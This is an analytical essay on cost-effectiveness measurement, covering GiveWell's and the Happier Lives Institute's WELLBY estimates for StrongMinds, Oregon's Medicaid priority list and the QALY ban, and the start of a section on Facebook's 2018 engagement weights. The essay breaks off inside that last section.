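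The 2026 Green Book therefore tells officials not to judge value for money by thresholds or by a single summary figure alone. A project with a ratio below one may be worth doing if it has large benefits that nobody can price, but projects with low ratios should still get rigorous scrutiny. Officials may use the ratios to compare different ways of meeting the same objective, but not to rank projects with different objectives, such as a flood barrier and a befriending scheme.

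It is unclear whether departments will follow the advice. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (June 2026) describes new summary tables that set out costs, benefits and risks together, so that decision makers do not rely on a single headline figure. The Treasury also acknowledges that the new approach is not yet normal practice in departments, and that the change will have to last without constant enforcement by central government.

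## Psychotherapy or bed nets: two evaluators and one unit

Donors often compare charities with quite different aims. The Green Book tells officials not to rely on ratios for this kind of comparison. StrongMinds, for example, treats depression in Uganda and Zambia. Its clients, mostly women, meet in small groups for 90 minutes a week, and a trained community worker helps them see how their relationships affect their depression. A donor could instead pay for bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation, or support GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

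Two organisations have compared these charities in WELLBYs. The Happier Lives Institute recommends charities according to how much they improve people's reported well-being. In 2021 it estimated that StrongMinds did 12 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers. GiveWell usually compares charities using its own weights for lives saved, health and income. Its assessment of the institute's work, written by senior researcher Alex Cohen and published in March 2023, reached a much lower figure (GiveWell, 2023). The institute has since lowered its own estimate, according to an update to its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023).

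| Estimate for StrongMinds | WELLBYs per $1,000 | Compared with cash |
|---|---|---|
| Happier Lives Institute, 2022 | 77 | about 10 times |
| Happier Lives Institute, March 2023 | 62 | 7.5 times |
| GiveWell, March 2023 | 17 | 2.3 times |
| Happier Lives Institute, November 2024 | 40 | 5.3 times |

GiveWell cares more about how StrongMinds compares with the other grants it could make, such as bed nets. Cohen put those at 70 WELLBYs per $1,000, which makes StrongMinds about 25 per cent as cost-effective. He thought anything from 5 to 80 per cent was possible. The choice of unit made little difference, since Cohen got 20 per cent when he used disability-adjusted life years, which count healthy life lost to illness and early death.

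### From a depression score to a WELLBY

Most trials of psychotherapy measure depression and don't ask about life satisfaction. The institute therefore reached its 2022 figure in four steps:

1. Combine the trials to estimate how much therapy improves the recipient's mental health. The answer was 1.69 standard deviations for one year, or an equivalent such as half that improvement for twice as long.
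2. Add the benefit to the rest of the household. The institute assumed 4.85 other people, each gaining 53 per cent as much as the recipient, which raises the total to about 6.
3. Assume that one standard deviation of depression is worth one standard deviation of life satisfaction, or 2.17 points. This gives 13 WELLBYs per course of treatment.
4. Divide by the cost of a course, $170, to get 77 WELLBYs per $1,000.

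About 72 per cent of the total comes from the second step, so most of the estimated benefit went to people who never attended a session.

The 53 per cent came from three studies of families in unusual trouble. In one, therapists treated the caregivers of children with nodding syndrome (a neurological disease); in another, depressed mothers of children with psychiatric illnesses; and in the third, children traumatised by car accidents. Untreated family members gained an average of 0.35 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.74). James Snowden then noticed that the institute had recorded an improvement for parents in the car accident study when they had got worse. Correcting this reduced the 53 per cent to 38 per cent, and StrongMinds' advantage over cash from 9.5 times to 7.5 times.

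### What the gap consists of

After that correction, the institute estimated that a course of treatment produced 10.5 WELLBYs. Cohen estimated 1.8, or 83 per cent less. Joel McGuire, a researcher at the institute, replied in the comments on Cohen's assessment and divided the gap of 8.7 WELLBYs roughly as follows.

| Source of disagreement | Happier Lives Institute | GiveWell | Part of the gap, in WELLBYs |
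|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to each other household member | 38% of the recipient's | 15% | 3.0 |
| Converting depression into life satisfaction | no discount | 28% off | 3.0 |
| Weaker effects outside trials | no discount | 25% off | 0.9 |
| How long the benefits last | no discount | 20% off | 0.9 |
| Participants telling researchers what they want to hear | no discount | 20% off | 0.5 |
| Journals publishing mainly successful trials | 11% off | a further 15% off | 0.4 |
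| People in the household | 5.9 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

(The parts add up to slightly more than 8.7 because of rounding.) Each of Cohen's discounts looks modest, but they multiply. The 28 per cent discount for conversion combines discounts of 10 and 20 per cent. Together with the other four, it leaves 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 29 per cent, of the original effect, before accounting for any disagreement about households.

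Most of these disagreements come from ordinary empirical uncertainty. Cohen doubted that the three studies applied to StrongMinds, because a sick child depends on its caregiver more than most relatives do. He also found studies of how closely family members' well-being moves together, which gave figures from 5 to 60 per cent, and settled on 15. McGuire could not see how Cohen had derived that number from this evidence. He agreed that the three studies deserved less weight than the institute had given them, but did not know what to use instead.

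The institute had assumed that the benefits fade to nothing over about five years. Cohen doubted that four to eight weeks of group therapy could do so much, and knew of no trial of this therapy in a poor country that had followed people for more than 15 months. McGuire pointed to two long-term trials of other therapies whose benefits faded more slowly than the institute's model predicted. About 200 experts had forecast the effect one of these therapies would have after four and a half years, and their median forecast was nearly a third too low. McGuire also suspected that Cohen had counted one worry twice, by letting doubts about therapy outside trials lower his estimates of both the size of the effect and its duration. These are good replies, though the trials tested other programmes.

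Bias in the answers is harder to test. In a Ugandan trial from 2003, researchers told everyone beforehand that the control group would get therapy later if it worked, which gave those already in therapy a reason to report that it had. The institute responded by citing a study of 1,545 people in which researchers told participants whether they expected good or bad results. This made no difference to how depressed participants said they were. Cohen answered that people who had spent weeks in a group would already have an opinion of the programme, and that a surveyor's remark would not change it. McGuire replied that people this hard to influence are unlikely to give false answers to please a surveyor. But they might still do so out of loyalty to the group's leader, which the study could not detect.

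Converting depression scores into life satisfaction is also partly an empirical matter. Cohen expected life satisfaction to vary less among depressed people than among others, which would make one standard deviation worth fewer points. McGuire checked four datasets from Britain, Australia, South Africa and Kenya and found that depressed people's life satisfaction varied about 4 per cent more on average.

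The rest of the disagreement about conversion is about what well-being is, so better data would not settle it. McGuire explained that the institute cares more about happiness than about life satisfaction, and suspects that depression questionnaires come closer to measuring happiness. If therapy improved people's mood more than their satisfaction with life, the institute would want to use the larger effect, while GiveWell, which cares more about life satisfaction, would use the smaller one.

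In its reply, the institute classifies every part of the 83 per cent cut. It accepts 5 per cent of the cut as clearly supported by evidence and about 45 per cent as plausible but of uncertain size. It is unsympathetic to the 35 per cent or so that concerns households, and thinks the evidence does not support the remaining 15 per cent, which is the discount for duration. It complains generally that Cohen's discounts were judgements rather than new evidence, as Cohen himself says. But applying no discount is also a judgement, and for some of these problems zero is the least likely value.

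### Agreement on 1.8

The two sides had always agreed on much. Cohen's undiscounted estimate of the direct effect on recipients was close to the institute's. Both estimated that cash transfers produced about 8 WELLBYs per $1,000, and both expected to learn from a large trial then under way in Uganda.

That trial (Baird and colleagues, 2024) found only a small effect. The Happier Lives Institute (2025) gives it 20 per cent of the weight in its current estimate, which also draws on 84 other trials and on StrongMinds' own records. It argues that the trial differed from StrongMinds' normal work. The clients were adolescents, inexperienced young people with too little supervision led the groups, and 44 per cent of the participants never attended. StrongMinds was also working through a new partner for the first time. But the trial may be more relevant than the institute allows, because Cohen's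 discount for therapy outside carefully run trials was meant to cover failures like these, and StrongMinds now provides 78 per cent of its therapy through partners.

The institute now assumes that each other member of the household gains 16 per cent as much as the recipient, almost exactly Cohen's guess. Its estimate of the total effect has fallen to 1.80 WELLBYs per course, the same as his 2023 estimate for GiveWell. The match is partly a coincidence, because StrongMinds has since cut its course from 12 weeks to 6 and the institute calculated its estimate differently.

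Cohen and the institute get different results per dollar because they use different costs. Cohen used $105 per person and got 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, while the institute uses $45 and gets 40. At the $170 the institute used in 2022, 1.8 WELLBYs per person would come to less than 11 per $1,000, not much better than cash. So a donor who wants to know whether therapy still beats cash by a wide margin should check what StrongMinds now spends and what its partners contribute.

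### The neutral point

To compare therapy with bed nets, an evaluator also needs a neutral point, the level on a well-being scale at which life is neither good nor bad for the person. The neutral point does not affect the comparison between therapy and cash, because both raise the scores of people who would be alive anyway. But a child saved by a net would otherwise have no score, so the evaluator has to measure the value of her life from the neutral point.

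The usual method is to subtract the neutral point from the person's expected life satisfaction and multiply by the years she gains. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a charity spends $5,000 to save the life of someone who then lives another 50 years at a satisfaction of 4. If the neutral point is 0, she gains 4 × 50 = 200 WELLBYs, or 40 per $1,000, the same as therapy. If the neutral point is 2, she gains 2 × 50 = 100, or 20 per $1,000, and therapy does twice as much good per dollar.

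Researchers have tried to find the neutral point by asking people. Samuel Dupret of the Happier Lives Institute compiled their results for *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a briefing from The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research. The Unjournal produced the briefing with the help of AI and asks readers to check the figures. The last column below applies some of the results Dupret compiled to the stylised example.

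| Neutral point | Where it comes from | WELLBYs per $1,000 from saving lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, asked when life is worse than dying | 34 |
| 1 | HM Treasury's assumption | 30 |
| 1.26 | 79 people in Britain, asked when life is no longer worth living | 27 |
| 2.39 | about 1,800 people in three countries, asked to compare policies that save lives | 16 |
| 5.3 | 128 people in Britain, asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | −13 |

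The last row implies that saving this person's life would be bad for her. More likely, the question was the wrong one to ask, since a person can be more dissatisfied than satisfied and still be very glad to be alive. Without that question, the answers still differ by almost two points, and the sample from Africa, where the nets go, is small.

The tie at zero depends on the invented figures. In 2022 the institute assumed that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented a death for $3,000 and that the person saved would live 50 more years with a life satisfaction of 4.95. With Cohen's preferred neutral point of 0.5, that gives 74 WELLBYs per $1,000, before adding smaller benefits such as sparing a family its grief. If therapy produces 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, nets stay ahead until the neutral point passes 2.5. If therapy produces 17, they stay ahead until it reaches about 3.9.

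### How bad it is to die

These calculations assume that someone who dies loses all the well-being she would have had, a view philosophers call deprivationism. On the time-relative interest account, the loss matters less if she had weak psychological ties to her future self, so death is less bad for a baby than for a young adult. Epicureans think death is not bad at all for the person who dies, because she no longer exists to suffer the loss.

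In the online discussion of the institute's *Talking through depression*, a reader quotes its figures for bed nets as about 56 WELLBYs per $1,000 on the deprivationist view, 29 on the time-relative view and 7 on the Epicurean one. Therapy, at 40, produces fewer WELLBYs per dollar than bed nets on the first view and more on the other two, and no trial could show which view is right.

The institute complained that GiveWell had chosen assumptions about as favourable to saving lives as possible, deprivationism and a low neutral point, without mentioning that other assumptions would reverse the ranking. Cohen acknowledges in a footnote that his assumptions give among the highest values for preventing a death. The institute takes no position of its own on these assumptions. McGuire, speaking for himself, preferred a neutral point near 2 and gave the three views roughly equal weight, which produced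 an estimate of 29 WELLBYs per $1,000 for bed nets, compared with his estimate at the time of 62 for therapy.

Cohen also tested the institute's figures against intuition. Even on assumptions that favour saving lives, they implied that treating 17 people for depression was worth as much as preventing one death from malaria. He doubted that donors or the people they help would accept that exchange, though he was unsure how much weight such doubts should have. One reader went further and compared the institute's method to a thermometer that reads 1,000 degrees in a living room, which people would throw away rather than adjust the reading downwards and use it.

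The comparison is too harsh, because the absurdity, if it is one, came from particular inputs that later evidence has changed. At 1.8 WELLBYs per course, about 124 courses of therapy would equal the same life. But the reader had a point, because there was no reason to suspect either number from the totals alone, which were 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 for therapy and about 80 for nets. Cohen became suspicious by working out what they meant for actual people.

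### Whether every point counts the same

To add WELLBYs linearly is to count each point equally, as the Treasury does. The Unjournal held a workshop on this practice in March 2026, with researchers from both sides of the argument about measurement and staff from two organisations that fund or recommend charities. According to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026), the economist Caspar Kaiser named four things that have to be true before WELLBYs can do the job:

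- People use the scale in the same way before and after they get help.
- A step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 7 to 8.
- There is a usable neutral point, if the choice involves saving lives.
- Life satisfaction is the right thing to measure.

Another economist, Miles Kimball, warned against treating the size of the steps as purely technical, because how much extra weight to give a step near the bottom depends partly on how much one cares about inequality.

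In the median weights from Layard and Oparina's survey, a step from 2 to 3 counts for 100 and one from 3 to 4 for 83. With these weights, therapy in the stylised example still scores far higher than saving lives if the neutral point is 2, whichever of these steps its clients take. If the neutral point is 0, the two no longer tie. Assuming that the two lowest steps, which the survey left out, are also worth 100 each, saving lives scores 3,830 per $1,000. Therapy scores 4,000 if it moves people from 2 to 3, but only 3,320 if it moves them from 3 to 4.

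Unlike bed nets, therapy can teach people to judge their lives less harshly, which might raise their scores without improving anything else. Kaiser told the workshop that researchers know nothing about whether therapy, cash or nets change how people use the scale. He suggested adding at least two short questions to future trials, each describing a life and asking people how they would rate it if it were theirs. If the therapy group rates the same life higher than the control group does, the therapy has changed how people use the scale.

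The two funders drew different conclusions from the day. Matt Lerner of Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, said that much of the value comes from ranking options correctly. His team's estimates differ from the Happier Lives Institute's by at most two to five times, which he considered small in the context of all philanthropy. Peter Hickman of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, still worried that people give higher answers to please researchers. He thought the choice between improving lives and saving them probably depends mainly on how bad death is. Michael Plant, the institute's director, said he didn't have a solution to that choice.

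(The Unjournal's *Wellbeing Pivotal Questions* (2026) describes the institute and GiveWell as 16 times apart. That is the distance between the two ends of GiveWell's own range, 5 and 80 per cent. Their central estimates in 2023 differed by less than four times.)

A donor can be fairly confident that StrongMinds helps people, since even the bottom of GiveWell's range is above zero. She can be less sure that it does more good than cash. Both central estimates favour therapy, but the bottom of the range, 5 per cent of GiveWell's 70 WELLBYs, is 3.5, less than half of what cash achieves. She can't use WELLBYs to compare therapy with bed nets until she has chosen a neutral point and a view of how bad death is. The Happier Lives Institute's current estimate of 40 WELLBYs is 57 per cent of GiveWell's 70, well inside the range that Cohen thought possible. At the end of 2023, the institute kept StrongMinds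 as a top charity in its advice to donors and added the Against Malaria Foundation as another.

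## Oregon's 1990 ranking of medical treatments

Cohen tested the figures for therapy by working out what they implied for actual people. In 1990 an Oregon commission tested a ranking of hundreds of medical treatments in the same way and discarded it.

Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, run by the states and partly funded by the federal government. In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old on Medicaid, died in Oregon after the state had stopped paying for the bone marrow transplant he needed. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, answered the outcry by arguing that thousands of poor people in Oregon lacked even basic care (Perry and Hotze, 2011, *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*). The state decided to cover more people and, when money was short, to pay for fewer kinds of treatment.

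In 1989 Oregon's legislature created a Health Services Commission to rank treatments from most to least important. The legislature would pay for as much of the list as the budget allowed, starting at the top, and could not change the order. Each item paired a condition with a treatment, such as pneumonia with antibiotics.

(Accounts of the first draft differ on its length. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, give 709 pairs, which is close to the length of later versions. *Medicaid Rationing in Oregon* mentions cost figures for some 1,600 services, and Perry and Hotze about 2,000 procedures.)

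### Penalties for a cough and a blocked nose

The commission had to estimate how much health each treatment produced. According to DiPrete and Coffman's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, the commission soon found that it would have to rely on clinical experience for most treatments. It asked hundreds of specialists what usually happens to patients who get a particular treatment, an alternative or no treatment.

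To put these outcomes on one scale, the commission adapted the Quality of Well-Being scale, which Robert Kaplan and colleagues had developed in California. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a 1992 evaluation by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains the scoring. Full health scores 1 and death 0. A patient loses points for a symptom and for limits on moving around, physical activity and social activity. On Kaplan's weights, a patient who has a cough (0.257), spends most of the day in bed or a chair (0.077) and can manage only self-care (0.061) scores 1 − 0.395 = 0.605. If he would otherwise have stayed in that state, a treatment that restores him to full health for two years produces 2 × 0.395 = 0.79 QALYs.

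To get weights from its own residents, Oregon surveyed them by telephone in early 1990. Interviewers made about 4,500 calls and completed 1,001 interviews. People rated six limitations and 23 symptoms from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health), imagining that each problem was permanent and the only one they had.

Penalties of this kind are coarse. In Kaplan's table, a single penalty of 0.170 covers earache, crooked teeth, a blocked nose and any trouble hearing. A patient in a coma loses 0.407 for unconsciousness and 0.273 for being in hospital, in bed and unable to look after herself. The total, 0.68, is only four times the penalty for a blocked nose.

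The commission then divided each treatment's cost by the health it produced and ranked the treatments from the lowest cost per unit of health to the highest.

### Tooth caps and appendicitis

Some invented figures illustrate how a small benefit can come out ahead of a rescue.

| | Tooth cap | Operation for appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $60 | $6,000 |
| Gain in health score | 0.05 | 1 |
| Years the gain lasts | 10 | 40 |
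| QALYs | 0.5 | 40 |
| Cost per QALY | $120 | $150 |

The operation does 80 times as much good as the cap but costs 100 times as much, so the cap ranks higher. With $6,000 the state could pay for one operation and gain 40 QALYs, or for 100 caps and gain 50.

Baron and Ubel report that in the real draft, surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb, which can kill) ranked about the same as caps for teeth with exposed or nearly exposed pulp. DiPrete and Coffman report that treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The list conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not, and the commission never sent it to the legislature.

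DiPrete and Coffman are only half right to conclude that a cost-utility analysis can measure what it costs to remedy a condition but not how important the remedy is. The health weights are supposed to measure importance, and in the invented example they make the operation 80 times as important as the cap. The analysis then divides by cost, which ranks treatments in the order to buy them rather than by importance. The law required services to be ranked from most to least important, and anyone who read the draft as that ranking would have found it absurd even if every figure in it had been correct.

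However, the figures were unlikely to be correct, because people cannot rate a bad tooth over the telephone to within 0.02 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). If the cap raises the health score by 0.03 instead of 0.05, it costs $200 per QALY and drops below the operation.

### Rescue, bad data, or the way people read a list

David Hadorn, a physician, argued in 1991 that better data would not have fixed the draft ranking. People feel a strong duty to save someone whose life is in danger, whatever it costs. Philosophers and health economists call this the rule of rescue, and cost per QALY does not account for it.

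David Eddy, also a physician, blamed the way the ranking was carried out. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to a medical journal, summarises the faults he found: errors in the cost data, imprecise descriptions of the states of health, the omission of important values and the misuse of one particular method. Eddy counted the rule of rescue among the omitted values, along with the satisfaction people take in knowing that others will get help. If that satisfaction is part of people's well-being, a fuller measure would include it. But someone who thinks we owe rescue to the dying even when we could do more good elsewhere rejects the aim of doing the most good, so a better measure of well-being would not satisfy them.

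Other researchers tried to build such priorities into the weights. Someone may rate a condition as halfway between death (0) and full health (1), which implies that curing 100 people does as much good as saving 50 lives. Yet she might rather save 25 lives than cure the 100. That choice implies a weight of at least 0.75, which gives curing the condition at most half as much credit as her rating did.

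Baron and Ubel suspected that the trouble came partly from how people look at rankings. In an earlier experiment, most people preferred a road safety programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million to one that saved 30 for $12 million. Other people had to say how many lives the expensive programme must save to be equally attractive. They usually gave a number above 100, which implies that the cheaper programme is better if the expensive one saves only 100. Psychologists call this difference the prominence effect. When choosing, people concentrate on the feature that seems most important, which here is lives saved, but they pay more attention to cost when they have to supply a number.

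To find out whether this applied to Oregon, Baron and Ubel asked 70 people online to rate 16 treatments, taking their costs into account. Each person then saw the treatments ranked by his or her own ratings and could mark any as too high or too low. Forty-seven wanted changes. They had a weak tendency to move expensive treatments up, with an average correlation of 0.11. In a third experiment, the researchers asked only about benefits, divided by cost themselves and showed people the resulting ranking. The correlation rose to about 0.4. It was just as high when they measured benefit by asking how many lives saved would be as good as treating 100 people.

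The stronger result is not clear evidence of a prominence effect. In the first experiment, a tenfold increase in cost lowered people's ratings by only about 2.5 points out of 100, whereas someone looking for the most good per dollar would have cut them by 90%. People gave cost very little weight even when told to consider it. A list that divided by cost was therefore bound to look wrong to them, and Hadorn could explain that equally well.

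Baron and Ubel also found support for Eddy's complaint about measurement. They cite a study in which people rated life with a harmless, pea-sized cyst on the hand at 92 out of 100. If that rating is taken literally, removing 12 or 13 such cysts does as much good as keeping one person alive for the same length of time. In their second experiment, people gave lower ratings after first deciding whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death, and these ratings better matched how they wanted the final list to look. If the people Oregon telephoned also overstated how bad mild complaints are, those complaints ranked too high on the list.

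### Comparing the lists with published estimates

*Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the draft and the three lists that followed it with cost-effectiveness estimates in the economic literature and with Oregon's own data. A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

| List | Correlation with published estimates | Correlation with Oregon's own data |
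|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −0.08 | +0.99 |
| 1991 | +0.39 | +0.06 |
| 1992 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1993 | +0.24 | −0.03 |

The commission's 1990 draft ranking followed its own cost-effectiveness figures almost perfectly, but those figures were unrelated to the estimates economists had published. So the draft can't be good evidence that cost per QALY, competently measured, produces absurd priorities. After the commissioners stopped ranking by cost-effectiveness and relied more on judgement, their lists were closer to the published estimates than the draft had been.

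This evidence supports Eddy more than Hadorn, but Tengs and colleagues do not refute Hadorn. Published estimates have errors too, and a list that matched them exactly might still offend people who believe in the rule of rescue. Nobody has tested this, because Oregon never published a second list ranked purely by cost-effectiveness.

### The optimiser's curse

Even if the errors averaged zero, the options at the top of a long list would look better than they were. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimiser's curse in 2006. An option can reach the top because it is good or because someone has overestimated it, and a longer list is more likely to include a large overestimate.

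Suppose every treatment really produces 10 QALYs per $1,000, and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 2.

| Options compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking one, in standard deviations | Its average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | about 11 |
| 4 | 1.03 | about 12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | about 15 |
| 700 | 3.1 | about 16 |

An official who picks the best of a shortlist of four, as under the Treasury's procedure, will find it somewhat worse than estimated, and the shortfall will be much larger for someone who picks the best of 700, even though no single estimate was biased. Oregon had a smaller problem because it funded most of its list. If all 641 treatments on the 2026 list are equally good, the state has overestimated the 470 it funds by an average of only 0.45 standard deviations.

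The correction is to move each estimate towards the average for all the options. Let V be the variance of the true values and E the variance of the error in an estimate. Then:

corrected estimate = average + V/(V + E) × (estimate − average)

An estimate with a small error barely moves, while one with a large error moves most of the way to the average. This greatly changes the estimate for the tooth cap. Suppose the gain in health score has an error of 0.02 for both treatments, the average treatment yields 5 QALYs per $1,000, and the true values have a standard deviation of 2.

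| | Tooth cap | Operation for appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated QALYs per $1,000 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 3.3 | 0.13 |
| V/(V + E) | 0.26 | almost 1 |
| Corrected QALYs per $1,000 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

The operation now ranks ahead of the cap. The same small error in the health score is 40 per cent of the cap's benefit and 2 per cent of the operation's. When the commission divided by cost, its results were therefore most erratic for cheap treatments with slight benefits, and erratic results tend to land at the top or bottom of a list. This is one plausible reason why trivial dental work ranked so high.

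Shrinking the estimates has limits. The commission would have needed to know how much the true values varied. If their standard deviation is 6 and not 2, the cap's corrected figure is 7.5 and stays ahead. If all the errors are equally large, every estimate shrinks by the same proportion, so the figures become more accurate but their order doesn't change. The formula also can't correct an error that the estimates share. If people overrate every mild complaint, the average for mild complaints is wrong as well, and moving the estimates towards it doesn't help. Nor can the formula correct for anything the measure leaves out, so more arithmetic of this kind would not fix the problem of training a language model to maximise a flawed score.

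### The federal rejection

After dropping the draft, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by importance. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. The commission ordered treatments within each category by effectiveness and cost, and the commissioners then moved items by hand.

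Oregon needed federal permission to use the list. Louis Sullivan, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused permission in August 1992, mainly because of the new Americans with Disabilities Act. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the department's analysis, in which federal lawyers found considerable evidence that the list rested partly on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's.

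They objected mainly to the telephone survey. People without a disability tend to think life with it is worse than disabled people report, and the commission had admitted finding this pattern in its own results. Oregon answered that the survey had only a limited effect on the final list. But when its statisticians replaced the survey's values with a constant 0.5, more than 120 services moved at least 30 places, and one moved 161. The lawyers also objected that the state would pay for liver transplants for cirrhosis (line 366) unless alcohol had caused it (line 690), with no apparent medical reason for the difference.

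This complaint is about the survey's accuracy. If paralysed people's lives go better than outsiders imagine, a weight based on outsiders' answers is a bad measure of well-being, and anyone whose ethics is based on welfare should want to correct it.

Another objection to QALYs applies even when the weights are accurate. Suppose a year with paralysis has a weight of 0.6. Saving a paralysed woman who then lives 30 years produces 18 QALYs, while saving someone who lives those years in full health produces 30. Many people think the two have an equal claim to rescue. Raising the weight to 0.9 increases the woman's figure to 27, but it also cuts the value of preventing 30 years of paralysis from 12 QALYs to 3, which makes treatments for disability look less worthwhile. No weight can value both lives equally and still give credit for preventing paralysis, so a state that wants both has to add a rule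 of fairness to its measure of well-being.

Oregon removed the survey results. DiPrete and Coffman recall that federal officials would accept only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs, and that the commissioners did not think their original method was biased. Much of what the public had told the commissioners about health still influenced the list through their own judgement, where it was harder to inspect. The federal government approved the plan, and Oregon began using the list in 1994.

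### Nine categories and a formula

The commission rebuilt its method in 2006 and put the new list into use in 2008. Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) describes nine categories with weights from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for care that makes little difference. Commissioners score each item for its effects on healthy life, suffering, other people and vulnerable groups. They multiply the sum of these scores by the category's weight, the treatment's effectiveness and the share of patients who need it.

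Treatments are ranked by score, and cost is used only to break ties. Treatment for schizophrenia scores 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600, while treatment for a mild sprain scores 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2.

The commissioners had to move fewer than 5 per cent of items by hand, compared with over 70 per cent under the previous method. This is limited evidence that the ranking had improved, because they had chosen the category weights themselves and would naturally agree with most of the results. Some of the weights are also odd when taken literally. Routine dental examinations are in a category weighted 95 and surgery for appendicitis is in one weighted 40, so the surgery needs 2.4 times as many points on everything else to rank equally.

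Errors in the ranking mattered little as long as the state paid for most of the list. DiPrete and Coffman expected the new method to change the ranking considerably but leave almost the same services unfunded. They report an actuary's estimate that the funded services cost about 90 per cent as much as the whole list, because much of the most expensive care ranked high. The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* cites research estimating that Oregon's Medicaid programme saved only 2 per cent. The federal government was reluctant to let the state fund fewer services when money ran short.

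### A ban on QALYs, and the end of the ranking

The Health Evidence Review Commission (2022), which took over the list in 2011, acknowledged that QALYs had still been a factor in its coverage decisions. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1508* (2024) ended this by forbidding the commission to rely on any "quality of life in general" measure when it judges the value or cost-effectiveness of a service. The commission may still read a study that mentions QALYs if a trained staff member first finds that they did not influence the conclusions the commission relies on, and removes every reference to them.

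Disability Rights Oregon's *Big Wins from the Short 2024 Legislative Session* (2024) celebrated the law as the first of its kind in any state. Drug companies had their own reasons to support it. The Lund Report's *Bill targets cost control technique critics call discriminatory* notes that states, like insurers, get some of their bargaining power from the measures the law bans. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a similar federal ban would add $505 million to Medicaid spending through 2033 because states would have less leverage over drug prices.

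QALYs were probably no longer keeping disabled people from treatment in Oregon. Gingerich (2024), the commission's director, reports in the presentation *Changes to HERC statute* that in most recent cases QALYs had supported covering more. The law still requires the commission to consider cost-effectiveness. The commission can compare two drugs by their cost per heart attack prevented, but the law leaves it no common unit for comparing a heart drug with a hearing aid.

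The ranking is now ending for a different reason. When the federal government renewed Oregon's permission in 2022, it required the state to stop using the list to limit coverage by 1 January 2027. Some organisations that manage care for Medicaid patients objected, and COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List* (2025) describes an attempt to keep the list. According to a letter from the Oregon Health Authority (2026), federal officials confirmed in January 2026 that the state may no longer refuse a treatment because it ranks below the funding line. A bill to align state law with the federal requirement failed in the 2026 session.

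Wilson's *Notice of Intent* (2026) sets out the state's draft plan for the change. Oregon pays for 470 of the list's 641 lines. Under the plan, the state will keep the list as a guide to which treatments are medically necessary for which conditions, but officials will no longer use it to weigh one patient's condition against another's. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* gives tension headaches and fibromyalgia as examples of conditions that will gain coverage. Wilson estimates that the additional services will cost about 0.7 per cent of what the state pays the organisations that manage patients' care.

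## Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed

Facebook's software ranks the available posts each time a user opens the app, and by 2021 it was doing this for nearly three billion people. Nobody checks a feed before the user sees it, whereas Oregon's commissioners could read their draft ranking and discard it.

In January 2018 Facebook began to change how it ranked posts in its news feed. It planned to show people more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands (*Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’*, Fortune, 2018). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, justified the change as good for users' well-being. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), he cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was not as good for people as interacting with each other. He expected users to spend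 less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

The company also had a commercial reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. This may help explain why Facebook chose to measure "meaningful" interaction by counting the same activities that were declining, though it doesn't make the research wrong.

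### Thirty points for a comment

Adam Mosseri, then head of the news feed, explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about, and show those higher up. To compare one kind of interaction with another, the company gave each a number of points. Hagey and Horwitz found these in internal documents:

| What a user does | Points |
|---|---|
| Likes a post | 1 |
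| Reacts with an emoji, reshares without adding text, or replies to an invitation | 5 |
| Writes a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how the feed used weights of this kind. For each post, the software used more than 10,000 signals to predict how likely a given user was to respond in various ways. It combined the weighted predictions with other factors into a single score, and sorted the posts by score.

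A simplified example with invented percentages shows how this can go wrong. One post is a friend's photograph of her new baby, and the other insults a politician.

| Response | Chance for the photograph | Points | Chance for the insult | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 30% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 6% | 0.30 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Total | | 0.90 | | 1.55 |

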